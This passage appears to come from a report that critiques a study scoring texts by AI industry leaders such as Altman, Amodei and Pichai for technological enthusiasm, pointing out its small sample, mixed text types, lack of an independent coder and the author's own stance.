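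Five out of seven is weak evidence of a trend, because at least five would move up 23% of the time if each author were equally likely to move up or down. Two texts per person are also too few to distinguish a change of mind from a change of subject. Altman's score jumped within a year, between a newspaper article about who would control AI and a blog post about the prosperity it would bring. Amodei's rose between a speech about Anthropic's safety policy and an essay about the good that AI could do, though he was asking for regulation throughout.

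The way Pérez-Urbina chose the texts made this problem worse. When an author had written more than two, he preferred texts of different types, such as one blog post and one newspaper article, which helps to show the author's range but makes the earlier and later texts harder to compare. He warns that a difference in scores may reflect the audience or the occasion and not a change in conviction. He also left out short posts and most spoken remarks, so Musk, whose changes of position would have been interesting to score, is not among the seven. He mentions no second person who coded the texts independently, and he openly opposes the doctrine he was looking for.

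The score measures enthusiasm for technology, and a very enthusiastic person can still want strict rules. Pichai's two texts come closest to showing a change of position on governance, because both discuss regulation. In 2020 he wrote that good rules would consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability. In 2025, writing for the Paris summit, he wanted policy to address risks "without stymying innovation". He supported some regulation both times, but by 2025 he was more worried about too much of it.
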